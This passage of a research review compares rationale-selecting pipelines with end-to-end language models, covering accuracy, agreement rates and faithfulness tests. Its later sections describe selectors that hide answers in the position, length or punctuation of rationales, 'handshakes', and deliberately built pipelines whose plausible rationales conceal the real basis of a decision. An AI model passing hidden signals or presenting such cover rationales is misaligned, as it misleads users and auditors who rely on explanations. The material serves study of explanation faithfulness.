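Still, there is good evidence that irrelevant text itself lowers accuracy. Sourati and colleagues looked separately at questions for which the three retrieved pages included every marked page. On these questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.9 points lower than when it saw only the marked pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Newer models seem to be much less affected by extra pages. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points on these questions, but 35 to 39 when the search had missed a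 marked page.

Models sometimes answer more accurately from automatically selected pages than from the whole document. GPT-5.4 reached 77.9% with SimpleDoc, a system that ranks pages using summaries and can go back for more. It reached 72.3% with all pages and 78.8% with the marked ones. SimpleDoc cost about twice as much per question as reading the whole document.

Narrowing the evidence to part of a page can improve accuracy further. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific papers, models answered more accurately when given only the relevant page instead of the whole paper, and improved again when given only the relevant part of that page. People had marked those parts, and the gain can disappear if the selection is inaccurate.

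Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, measured the effect of length more directly with artificial texts. The score is the share of the evidence's benefit that a model keeps when the evidence sits inside a long text:

share kept = (full text − no evidence) / (marked evidence − no evidence)

For Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, the share fell from 0.999 at 4,000 tokens to 0.163 at 32,000. With retrieved passages instead of the full text, the share stayed at 1.000 at every length.

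The result reversed on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 0.80 with the marked evidence, 0.69 with the full text and 0.56 with three retrieved passages. The marked evidence again beat the full text, but the search often missed some of it. Stronger search methods narrowed some of the gaps without changing which condition scored higher.

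Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found the same problem with newer models, including GPT-5.5. Search by similarity finds at least one relevant passage much more reliably than it finds all the passages a question needs. Their comparison on news articles gave the full-text condition an advantage, because its input always contained the necessary articles, while the search had to find them among 609.

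An example from Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *LMMR*, shows why finding all the evidence is hard. The question is which team Joe Buck's father broadcast for. One article identifies the father as Jack Buck, but his job as a radio broadcaster for the St. Louis Cardinals appears in the biography of his brother, Bob. The question mentions neither Jack nor Bob, so a selector has to work out part of the answer before it can recognize the second piece of evidence.

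Song and colleagues' selector starts with one passage and scores the others by what they would add. On HotpotQA, this gave a small model an F1 of 61.5 with an average of 185 tokens of evidence, compared with 58.4 and 241 tokens for a standard search method. Shortening evidence with a general-purpose compression tool worked less well. It cut another retriever's evidence from 242 to 186 tokens, but F1 fell from 61.3 to 58.7. The researchers didn't test the model on the full text, so these results show that better selection helps but not whether it makes up for leaving out the rest of the text.

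### A price of transparency, or too narrow a rationale?

The lost accuracy can be seen as a trade-off for knowing where an answer came from. Jacovi and Goldberg question whether this trade-off is necessary, since people can highlight the reasons for a decision without becoming less accurate. They attribute the loss to the selector being an imperfect summarizer, and add that a summary may not suit the task at all. Their comparison with people is not entirely fair, because someone who highlights a document has usually read all of it and made up their mind, and doesn't then have to decide again from the highlights alone.

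In Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal, the model first answers from the full text, then a selector looks for a highlight from which the model gives the same answer. This loses no accuracy, but it gives up the pipeline's main advantage, which is that the answer comes from the highlight.

Accuracy may instead fall because the allowed form of rationale is too narrow, and much of the evidence supports this reading. The same one-stretch limit lowers accuracy far more on QuoRef than on SQuAD, and adding a few names in brackets recovers much of the loss. Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar problem in current systems, where a paragraph cut from a scientific paper may no longer show whose paper it came from. This matters if the question asks what "Smith et al." found.

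Accuracy can be low even when the evidence includes whole pages, if the model sees them only as images. On questions about tables in financial reports, GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% with images of the right pages and 68.5% when Sourati and colleagues added typed copies of the tables. Annotators had chosen the tables that each question needed, so a system that had to find the tables itself would probably gain less.

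A stronger answering model doesn't necessarily reduce this loss. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared answers based on word-for-word pieces of long conversations with answers based on items that another model had extracted from them. Answers based on the word-for-word pieces were more accurate by 15.9 percentage points. When newer models did both the extracting and the answering, both approaches improved, but the gap grew to 20.7 points. The stronger answering model could do more with the details in the original wording, but it couldn't use details that the extraction had dropped.

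When someone could point to the answer in the text, most of the loss looks fixable through better selection and more flexible rationales. But the scores with marked evidence are a somewhat generous target, since the annotators had already done the searching. In a mixed film review, by contrast, the verdict can depend on the balance of the whole text. A longer rationale would preserve more of that balance, but one that kept the entire review would avoid losing accuracy only by skipping the selection step.

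## How often do the two systems agree, and what does disagreement show?

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the honest student's answers with those of an end-to-end model, question by question. The agreement rate is the share of questions on which both give the same answer. It was 86.8% on SQuAD and 74.2% on QuoRef, or 57.5% on QuoRef without the bracketed names. The end-to-end model's exact match was much higher on the questions where the pipeline agreed with it:

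| Dataset and pipeline | Agreement rate (%) | End-to-end exact match where they agree | End-to-end exact match where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with brackets | 86.8 | 88.0 | 51.8 |
| SQuAD, without brackets | 87.4 | 87.7 | 52.2 |
| QuoRef, with brackets | 74.2 | 88.0 | 58.3 |
| QuoRef, without brackets | 57.5 | 87.3 | 70.9 |

### Which system is wrong when they differ?

The table gives only the end-to-end model's scores, but the pipeline's score on the disagreements follows from its overall score. Identical answers get identical marks, so the pipeline with brackets also scores 88.0 where the two agree. The rest of its overall score must come from the questions on which they differ:

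QuoRef: (68.2 − 0.742 × 88.0) / 0.258 ≈ 11%

SQuAD: (82.2 − 0.868 × 88.0) / 0.132 ≈ 44%

When the systems differ on QuoRef, the pipeline is right about 11% of the time and the end-to-end model 58%. On SQuAD, the figures are 44% and 52%. A disagreement on QuoRef is therefore usually a pipeline failure, while on SQuAD it is only weak evidence about which system is right.

The same arithmetic gives a breakdown for every 1,000 questions, if each question has only one right answer:

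| Outcome | SQuAD | QuoRef | QuoRef without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 764 | 653 | 502 |
| Same answer, wrong | 104 | 89 | 73 |
| Different answers, only the end-to-end model right | 68 | 150 | 301 |
| Different answers, only the pipeline right | 58 | 29 | 17 |
| Different answers, neither right | 6 | 79 | 107 |

Two different answers can both count as right if the dataset accepts several reference answers, such as "Velázquez" and "Diego Velázquez". Each such case would take one question from each of the "only" rows and add one to the "neither" row, so the "neither" figure is a minimum.

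Many SQuAD disagreements are small, judging by F1. On the questions where the systems disagree, the pipeline's F1 works out to about 68, compared with 76 for the end-to-end model. Both answers usually share words with the reference, so the systems must often differ only in where the answer starts or stops. On QuoRef, the pipeline's F1 is about 26 and the end-to-end model's is 69, so the pipeline mostly gives an entirely different answer.

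The brackets moved a net 167 questions per 1,000 on QuoRef from disagreement to agreement. The end-to-end model answered about 151 of them correctly. So most of the disagreements that disappeared were on questions that a model could already answer from the full passage, and that the pipeline had missed because a name was missing.

### Agreement rates in language models

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) reports the closest published figure for large language models. It compared answers from a full text with answers from the five 300-word chunks that a search tool ranked highest. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested on nine datasets. The two answers were identical on 63% of questions, and their scores were within 10 points of each other on 70%. Some of the identical answers were wrong.

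The agreement rate is lower than the honest student's on either dataset, but the questions were harder and the documents much longer. Some questions needed several steps of searching. Others didn't mention what the reader had to find. For example, one question about a long story was "What caused the shadow behind the spaceship?", but the passage that gives the cause doesn't mention the shadow.

In *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025), the full-text method answered 56.3% of 13,628 questions correctly and the retrieval method 49.0%. Only the full-text method was right on more than 2,000 questions, and only the retrieval method was right on almost 1,300. So in over a third of the cases where just one method was right, it was the retrieval method, which used less text. A pipeline answer that differs from the full-text answer therefore shouldn't automatically count as an error.

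For the models of late 2026, the available comparisons mostly give accuracies, which are compatible with a wide range of agreement rates. In Sourati and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 got 79.1% of questions right with all pages and 74.9% with three retrieved pages. If each question has one right answer, the two conditions must have agreed on at least 54% of questions, the smallest possible overlap between the two sets of right answers. They could have agreed on as many as 95.8%. Publishing the model's answers to each question under both conditions would give the exact rate without further tests.

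### Finding the cause of a disagreement

One QuoRef question, about a retelling of *A Christmas Carol*, is "who is Fran's son?" The honest student selected a sentence saying that Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew. The markup should have added the nephew's name but didn't. Suppose the end-to-end model answers "Fred", the nephew's name in Dickens's story, and the pipeline answers "Scrooge".

The obvious explanation is that the rationale lacks the name. But there are others, and each calls for a different extra run:

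| Possible cause | Extra run | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Give the pipeline's reader the sentences that people marked as evidence | The reader now answers "Fred" |
| Reader error | Give the end-to-end model only the pipeline's rationale | It finds an answer there that the reader missed |
| Use of text outside the rationale | Give the end-to-end model the text without the rationale | It still answers "Fred", but not when it has no text |
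| Parametric memory | Give the end-to-end model the question and no text | It still answers "Fred" |
| Training noise | Train a second end-to-end model from a different random start | The two end-to-end models also disagree on this question |

Several causes can be present at once. The passage may name Fred two sentences later, and the model may also know the story. The end-to-end model would then answer "Fred" with or without the text, so we couldn't tell from the two runs whether it used the passage or its memory when it had the text. Changing "Fred" to "Martin" throughout the passage would be more informative, because a model working from memory would still answer "Fred".

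The edit has to remove the old value everywhere it appears, though. Abbas and colleagues used edits of this kind to estimate how often models answered without relying on the supplied text. Their estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions fell from 18.7% to 8.2% after they corrected for places where the old value had survived.

"Missing evidence" should also cover rationales that contain the right sentence along with misleading ones. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to quote evidence from a document and then give a verdict. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against abstracts, GPT-4's quotations covered 77% of the human-marked evidence when its verdict was right and 75% when it was wrong. But the share of the quoted text that people had also marked fell from 84% to 12%. On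 medical trial reports, coverage itself fell from 62% to 33%, and quoting too little evidence needs a different fix from quoting too much.

Training noise is worth measuring first, because it determines how many disagreements to expect when nothing of interest has changed. Two neural networks trained on the same data will differ on some questions because they started from different random parameters. For a language model that isn't being retrained, the equivalent is to run the same prompt twice.

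That second run can differ even at settings that should make the output repeatable. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a study by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across runs of five models at such settings. Later work by Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to calculations whose results change slightly with the number of requests a server processes together. This effect can be eliminated, but doing so slows the model down.

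*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) shows how to allow for the noise. The study checked whether cited passages supported 132 claims, but it used shortened passages. Repeating the check with the same shortened passages changed 19 verdicts, while using the full passages changed 57. Without the first rerun, readers might have attributed all 57 changes to the missing text.

### Why the same answer can come from different evidence

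Agreement doesn't show that the end-to-end model used the same sentence as the pipeline. If the pipeline answers "Astarte" from one sentence, the end-to-end model may give the same answer based on another sentence or on what it learned about the myth in training. The two systems may also agree simply because both are usually right.

Take two systems that are each right on 80% of questions, with no connection between their errors. Both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. If each question has a single right answer, they must agree on at least those 64%, even if they never use the same evidence. For two systems with 90% accuracy the minimum is 81%, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They correct for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the systems achieve:

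adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the systems agree no more often than unconnected systems would, and 1 means they always agree. Chance agreement should also include matching wrong answers, but these are rare by chance when the answer can be any phrase in a passage. Without them, chance agreement between the end-to-end model and the honest student would be about 68% on SQuAD and 55% on QuoRef. The adjusted figures are then about 0.58 for SQuAD, 0.43 for QuoRef, and 0.27 for QuoRef without brackets, so the systems agree more often than their accuracies alone would produce.

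Differences in question difficulty can also produce this excess, so even the excess isn't evidence of a shared source. Suppose that both systems always get the easier half of the questions right, and that each independently gets 60% of the other half right. Both are still 80% accurate overall, but they now agree on at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 68% of questions, compared with at least 64% if all the questions were equally hard.

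Models can make the same error without using the same method, so shared errors are weaker evidence of a common method than the many ways to be wrong would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of standard tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Pairs from the same company did so slightly more often, and so did more accurate pairs. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar errors. As models improve, a given amount of agreement between a pipeline and an end-to-end model therefore becomes weaker evidence that they used the same text.

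Comparing only the final answers can also exaggerate small differences and hide large ones. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models choosing between two options, one with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other with 0.51 and 0.49. Their top choices differ although their probabilities are almost identical. Another pair, with 0.99 and 0.01 against 0.51 and 0.49, makes the same choice with very different confidence. Drawing each model's answer at random according to its probabilities doesn't distinguish the two pairs either, because both then agree about half the time. Comparing the probabilities directly is better where they are available.

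A stricter test would require the two systems to match on their evidence as well as their answers. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues give a model credit only if its answer is right and it cites the marked lines. In one of their tests, a long text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the model is asked who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. A model that answers "Stuart" but cites an irrelevant line fails. This catches some lucky answers, but a model can still guess "Stuart" and find the right line afterwards. Matching citations would show that both systems can recognize good evidence.

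### What to compare the agreement rate with

An agreement rate of 74% could be high or low, depending on what the same systems do under other conditions. Four controls cover most of the alternatives:

- **A second end-to-end model.** Its agreement with the first gives a practical ceiling, since both read the full text and differ only through training noise.
- **Random sentences.** The pipeline's reader gets the same amount of text from the same passage, but chosen at random. If agreement barely falls, the selector's choice made little difference.
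- **The text without the rationale.** The end-to-end model answers from everything the pipeline left out. If its answers survive, it didn't need the rationale, though it may have used it.
- **No text.** Each system sees only the question. This shows how many answers come from memory or from clues in the wording.

All figures in this example are invented except the 74%. Suppose two end-to-end models agree on 86% of questions, and the first agrees with the reader on 36% when the reader gets random sentences. The selector then accounts for 74 − 36 = 38 of a possible 86 − 36 = 50 points. If random sentences had given 70% agreement instead, the same 74% would be almost no evidence about the rationale.

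Randomly chosen words sometimes score as well as words chosen by a model's attention weights (numbers that set how much each word contributes to the model's internal calculations), or better. DeYoung and colleagues measured the sufficiency of words chosen by several methods and at random, with lower scores being better. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, attention-based and random words both scored 0.122. Without the random baseline, that might have looked like a respectable result. On e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based words scored 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random words.

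The no-text control can change what a score means just as much. Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with a document. If one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the document helped the first far more than the second. In Xia's tests on HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B reached an F1 of 0.30 with no text. On groups of questions that asked it to compare two things, its F1 was 0.74 without evidence and 0.70 with the marked evidence, so agreement on such questions can't show that either system used the evidence.

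These controls describe groups of questions better than single ones. A survey of 1,000 questions might show that the end-to-end model usually depends on the selected sentences, but not whether it did in the Astarte example.

### The same model, or another reader?

The pipeline's reader and the end-to-end model may be two separately trained networks. If the reader answers "Astarte" from the selected sentence, that sentence is enough for the reader, but it may not be enough for the end-to-end model, which has different parameters and may process it differently. The ERASER sufficiency score avoids this problem by running the same model twice, once on the full text and once on the rationale.

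The honest student falls in between, because the same parameters were trained on both selected sentences and full passages. In most pipelines the reader has trained only on short extracts, so its disagreements with an end-to-end model are partly due to this difference in training.

Elbakian and Carton ran the same-model comparison with GPT-4 on samples of 300 items per dataset. The evidence was what people had marked, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

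| Task | Full document | Marked evidence alone | Document without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 89.3 | 82.7 | 66.3 |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 84.3 | 90.7 | 63.3 |
| Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 77.7 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 80.9 | 92.0 | 72.1 |
| Health claims (HealthFC) | 73.3 | 85.0 | 67.7 |

GPT-4 did better with the evidence alone than with the whole document on four of the five tasks, and it did worse on all five when the evidence was removed. This is good reason to think the marked text affects GPT-4's answers. But the accuracies in the last column are still substantial, partly because there are only two or three possible verdicts, so a guess is often right.

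The result for Wikipedia comments also calls for caution, because people had marked evidence only in comments that contained an attack. The presence of evidence is therefore enough to reveal the verdict.

A well-known objection to running a model on cut-down text is that the model learned from complete passages, and a few isolated words may be unlike anything in its training data. If its confidence drops, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

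Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. They accept that, for a trained model, the removal did cause the drop, whatever the reason. Their complaint is that people expect a test of important words to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on things like the random numbers used to start training.

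They illustrate this with a model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special "mask" symbol. Every importance score depends on how the model responds to this symbol, but the model never saw it in the labelling task, so its response is largely an accident of how the model was set up.

The result also depends on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same words from film-review sentences in different ways. A BERT model's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when they replaced the words' internal representations with zeros than when they replaced the words with the mask symbol.

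Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, makes the cut-down inputs familiar to the model. For every training example, the model also gets a copy with the same correct label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowers accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raises accuracy on cut-down texts by up to 22.9 points.

Retraining also changes the faithfulness scores a great deal. On SNLI, the dataset to which e-SNLI adds marked evidence, the researchers' best search method found rationales with a sufficiency score of −1.65 points for an ordinary model and 14.16 for the retrained one (lower is better). With a simple random search, comprehensiveness on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 55.78 to 31.62. The ordinary models had looked easier to explain because it was easier to find scraps of text that pushed their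 confidence to an extreme. Sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets.

This remedy has limits when the goal is to check an existing end-to-end model, because retraining produces a new model and the test then applies to that one. Outsiders also can't retrain a commercial model. In question answering, a random cut will often remove the sentence with the answer, and rewarding the model for the right answer anyway could teach it to guess.

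The objection that short inputs are unfamiliar to the model is probably less serious for whole sentences than for scattered words, because current language models have seen plenty of short, complete sentences. A long document with a passage missing from the middle may be stranger. Random sentences serve as a control because they are about as unfamiliar as the selected ones. If the model keeps its answer with the selected sentences but not with random ones, the unfamiliarity of short inputs can't be the whole explanation.

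### Agreement as a signal of confidence

Disagreement between the two systems could still warn a user that an answer is doubtful, whatever evidence the systems used. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by giving an answer only when the pipeline and the end-to-end model agreed. On QuoRef, this raised exact match from 80.4 to 88.0 but left about a quarter of the questions unanswered.

By the breakdown above, withholding those answers on QuoRef avoids about 108 of the end-to-end model's 197 errors per 1,000 questions, but also withholds 150 right answers. On SQuAD, it avoids 64 of 168 errors and withholds 68 right answers. The remaining errors on SQuAD are often near misses, with an average F1 of about 61. Those on QuoRef average about 29 and include more answers that are simply wrong.

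The probability the end-to-end model gives its own answer is another signal of whether to trust that answer, and it takes less computation than also running the pipeline. One can accept only answers above a probability threshold and adjust the threshold to control how many questions are answered. On SQuAD, this worked about as well as using agreement with the pipeline. On QuoRef, it gave higher accuracy for the same share of questions answered. So anyone who only wants to know which answers to trust has little reason to build the pipeline, provided the model's probabilities are available.

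Another option is to let the reader decline to answer when details are missing, instead of making them up as the honest student often did. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, the model read the retrieved chunks first and got the full text only if it wrote "unanswerable". GPT-4o answered 57% of questions from the chunks, averaged across the datasets. The combined system scored 48.9, compared with 48.7 for the full text alone and 32.6 for the chunks alone, and used 61% as many tokens as the full text. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 77% of questions from the chunks. Its combined score was 46.4, three points below its full-text score, so it apparently answered too often from inadequate evidence.

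## Can the selector settle the answer before the reader sees anything?

Supporters of pipelines call them "faithful by construction" because the reader receives no part of the text except the rationale, so words outside the rationale can't have contributed to the reader's answer. As Jain and colleagues stress, this holds however complex the reader is, and whether or not the selector had good reasons for its choice. Nobody needs to run removal tests or look inside the network. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this guarantee "certification of exclusion".

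The guarantee matters most when people worry that a model is using something it shouldn't, such as a person's gender. An end-to-end model could cite a sentence about a job applicant's experience while its answer still depended on the word "she" in the next paragraph. If a pipeline's rationale contains no sign of the applicant's gender, the reader has no access to it. Changing the unselected text would not change the reader's answer as long as the rationale stayed the same.

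The selector takes the full text *x* as input in the pipeline equation, *m*(*x*) = reader(selector(*x*) ⊙ *x*), so rewriting the unselected text might change what it selects. For example, changing "she" to "he" could lead the selector to pass on a sentence about the applicant's promotions instead of one about a career break. The word would then change the reader's answer without ever reaching the reader.

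### Answers hidden in the selection

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its users wouldn't expect. In their main example, the selector predicts the answer from the full text, then selects words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for another. The reader learns to predict the answer from the words' position and ignores their meaning.

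In the older designs, the selector can encode an answer in the position of the words it keeps, because dropped words become zeros instead of disappearing and the reader can tell where the remaining words stood. A rationale of 14 consecutive words can start at 132 different places in a 145-word beer review, and a positive-or-negative verdict needs only two. A reader that receives plain text, like the honest student's, can't see positions, but it could still respond to the rationale's length, its punctuation (commas for one answer, full stops for another), or the absence of evidence for every answer but one.

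*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already described this failure, calling it "degeneration". If the selector sends the reader only the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, the reader can get every answer right. These one-word rationales meet the usual requirements of being short and sufficient, so training on the answers alone does not favor sensible ones. Giving the selector the predicted label can make this worse. One reviewer wrote that a beer looked "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", and a selector given the label kept only ". looks", "no" and "no".

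Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, give an example that is harder to spot, which they call a "handshake":

| The review contains | The selector passes on | The reader's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1.0 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.1 |
| "good" without either word | "good" | 0.8 |
| None of these | Nothing | 0.5 |

The word "good" matters in three of the four cases but appears in the rationale in only one.

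Camburu and colleagues looked for handshakes in Lei and colleagues' beer-review system by feeding each rationale back in as if it were a complete review. When the selector in the example receives only "very", it passes on nothing and the score drops to 0.5, which reveals the handshake. The real system changed its selection for 15.9% of reviews when rating appearance, 39.2% for palate and 72.0% for aroma. Camburu and colleagues call these changes only potential handshakes, because dropping a stray "the" also counts as a change.

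### What the selection pattern gives away

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the pattern of selected words contains the answer. They took the masks from trained pipelines, without any of the words, and trained a new neural network to predict each pipeline's decision from its mask. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
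| Film-review sentences, 2 grades | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup topics | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

They also tried to predict the decisions from the rationale's length and its number of commas, full stops, capital letters and similar characters. For Lei and colleagues' system on IMDB, these counts predicted the decision 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% when they came from the full review. Selection had apparently made the counts more informative.

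Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results show that a reader could use the pattern, but not that it does. A selector can also leave a pattern without settling the answer in advance. If unhappy reviewers complain at length, a selector that picks out complaints will keep more words from negative reviews, and the mask will predict the decision even if the reader uses only the words. The chance levels also assume that the pipeline gives each answer equally often. If it labels 55% of reviews positive, guessing "positive" every time will match its answer 55% of the time. Such an imbalance alone could account for FRESH's 54.2% on IMDB, but hardly for the 69.1%.

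A better test is to withhold information the reader needs and see whether the pipeline still answers correctly. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, did this with FEVER, where the model must judge whether a document supports or refutes a claim. A model trained on the documents alone got only 56% right. Holvoet trained a selector and reader together, with a penalty for selecting any words from the claim. The best versions selected none of the claim, yet were right 80% of the time when they kept 10% of the text and 78% when they kept 20%. A separate model, trained on full inputs, got only 49% right from the same selections.

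This is strong evidence that the readers were using something other than the ordinary meaning of the words. The penalty pushed them to do this, but some pipelines trained without it behaved similarly, selecting only 2% to 4% of the claim and still getting 75% to 77% right. Others trained without the penalty selected up to 94% of the claim. Holvoet attributes the difference to training's random starting point.

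An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how such a code could start. They trained a reader on a randomly chosen 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while a model trained on full reviews reached only about 58% from the same fragments. The reader did much worse on new reviews, so it had mostly learned chance patterns in the training data. Joint training can reinforce these patterns because it rewards the selector when the reader succeeds. If the reader happens to associate full stops with positive reviews, the selector learns to select full stops in positive reviews, and the full stop becomes a code for "positive". In one example, which Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the whole rationale for a positive verdict was a single full stop.

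### A respectable reason for a decision already made

A rationale consisting of a full stop looks wrong, but the other failure Jacovi and Goldberg describe, the "dominant selector", can produce one that looks fine. They imagine this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It passes on only the word "disappointed", from which the reader also predicts a negative review. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the verdict positive, but a user would think the system had simply misinterpreted the word "disappointed".

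The selector can make a word stronger evidence by choosing when to pass it on, so the reader is more accurate if it relies on that choice. As an invented example, suppose 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since people also write "not disappointed". If the reader received the word from every such review, answering "negative" would be right only 60% of the time. But if the selector passes the word on only when it has already classified the review as negative, and 95% of those classifications are right, answering "negative" is right 95% of the time.

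The same thing could happen in question answering. Suppose the selector works out from the whole passage that Astarte revived Eshmun, but gives the reader only the sentence in which Astarte sees him hunting. Astarte is the only other character named in that sentence, so the reader answers "Astarte". A careful user would notice that the sentence doesn't mention a revival. Missing support is harder to notice with yes-or-no questions and verdicts on reviews, because almost any text with the right tone will look like support.

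A selector that can settle the answer first also undermines the use of rationales in disputes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a long, mixed review of a book holder, from which one imaginary pipeline selects only the word "nice". If someone asks whether the product's sturdiness affected the verdict, the rationale can't settle the question, because sturdiness may have influenced the selector's choice of "nice".

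### A black box with a rationale attached

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, turn this into a general argument by building a pipeline that is useless as an explanation on purpose:

1. A black-box classifier reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. The selector passes on the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
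3. The reader learns to answer "positive" when it gets one word and "negative" when it gets two.

The reader sees only the rationale, and the pipeline is as accurate as the black box. Its rationales are faithful by the usual argument, but they explain nothing about the verdict.

This construction can even pass Camburu and colleagues' test. Suppose a positive review begins with "The", and the black box also classifies the word "The" alone as positive. When someone feeds the rationale "The" back in, the selector keeps it, so the test detects no handshake.

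Zheng and colleagues then make the trick harder to spot. Their selector passes on the three most positive words if the black box predicts a positive label, and the three most negative if it predicts a negative one. Suppose an invented review calls a film witty, warm and gorgeous, but also slow, confused and dull. The rationale will be either the three positive words or the three negative ones, and either set will look like a sensible reason. A single neural network could learn to imitate the black box and this selector together, and the result would look like any other pipeline.

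They conclude that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is no better than accepting an end-to-end model's answer, which goes a little too far. In the disguised version, "slow, confused, dull" supports a negative verdict, and a user can confirm that those words are in the review. But the user can't tell why they outweighed "witty, warm, gorgeous", which is what someone disputing the verdict would want to know.

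Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable real selectors are. They trained versions of the systems from Lei and colleagues and from Bastings and colleagues on sentences from film reviews, each labelled with one of five grades. They replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the edits that left the system's grade unchanged. People who checked 100 of the edits judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

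The selection nevertheless changed after 33.5% of edits in Bastings and colleagues' system and 22.6% in Lei and colleagues'. Most of these changes involved only one word. In Lei and colleagues' system, 78.3% of the changes were at the edited word, compared with only 29.6% in Bastings and colleagues', where many of the others were five or more words away. These seemingly erratic changes aren't evidence of a hidden code. If a sentence contains several equally good reasons for a grade, a selector without such a code could also switch between them after a small edit.

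In the user study, graduate students with machine-learning experience looked at ten examples of selections before and after an edit. For each of 20 new sentences, they saw two possible pairs of selections and picked the pair they thought the model had made. They got 45 of 80 right, or 56%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 16% of the time, so the students showed no clear understanding of the selector. But 80 answers are too few to rule out a modest understanding, and ten examples are not much to learn from.

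### Should the answer or the evidence come first?

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to how people interpret a rationale. They may see it as a summary written without an answer in mind, or as evidence for an answer already reached. A jointly trained pipeline guarantees neither, because the selector may have made a hidden prediction first. Jacovi and Goldberg propose "predict-select-verify", in which a model makes that prediction openly by answering from the full text first. The selector then picks text to support the answer, and the selection counts only if the same model gives the same answer from that text alone.

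The selector can't settle the answer in this design because the answer exists before the selector runs. The check guarantees that the selected text is enough for the model to give the same answer, but not that the text was the reason for the original answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also don't claim that the text includes everything the model considered. In the Iran review, the model could answer "negative" because of "Iran", and the selector could then select "disappointed". If the model also answers "negative" from "disappointed" alone, the check passes and the user doesn't find out about "Iran".

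The check is also easy to satisfy when there are only two possible answers. *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes the selector as building up a rationale until the model gives the same answer as before. A 145-word review contains 10,585 stretches of consecutive words, and the model has to call each one positive or negative. Even if only 5% matched the verdict on the full review, the selector would have more than 500 to choose from. A match means much more when the answer is "Astarte", since few sentences would lead the model to that name by chance.

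Jacovi and Goldberg recognize that many selections could succeed, and suggest a way to find informative ones. The user names a different answer and some text that seems to support it. If the model gives that answer from this text alone, the system searches for the smallest addition that restores the original answer. They tried this on a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones, which a model had mislabelled as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model chose "business". Adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline changed the label back to science and technology. For the Iran review, such a search might start from "Interesting movie" and find that adding "Iran" alone is enough to make the verdict negative.

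Zheng and colleagues raise the familiar objection that sentences with missing words are unlike the model's training data. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly dealt with this by including randomly cut-down texts in training.

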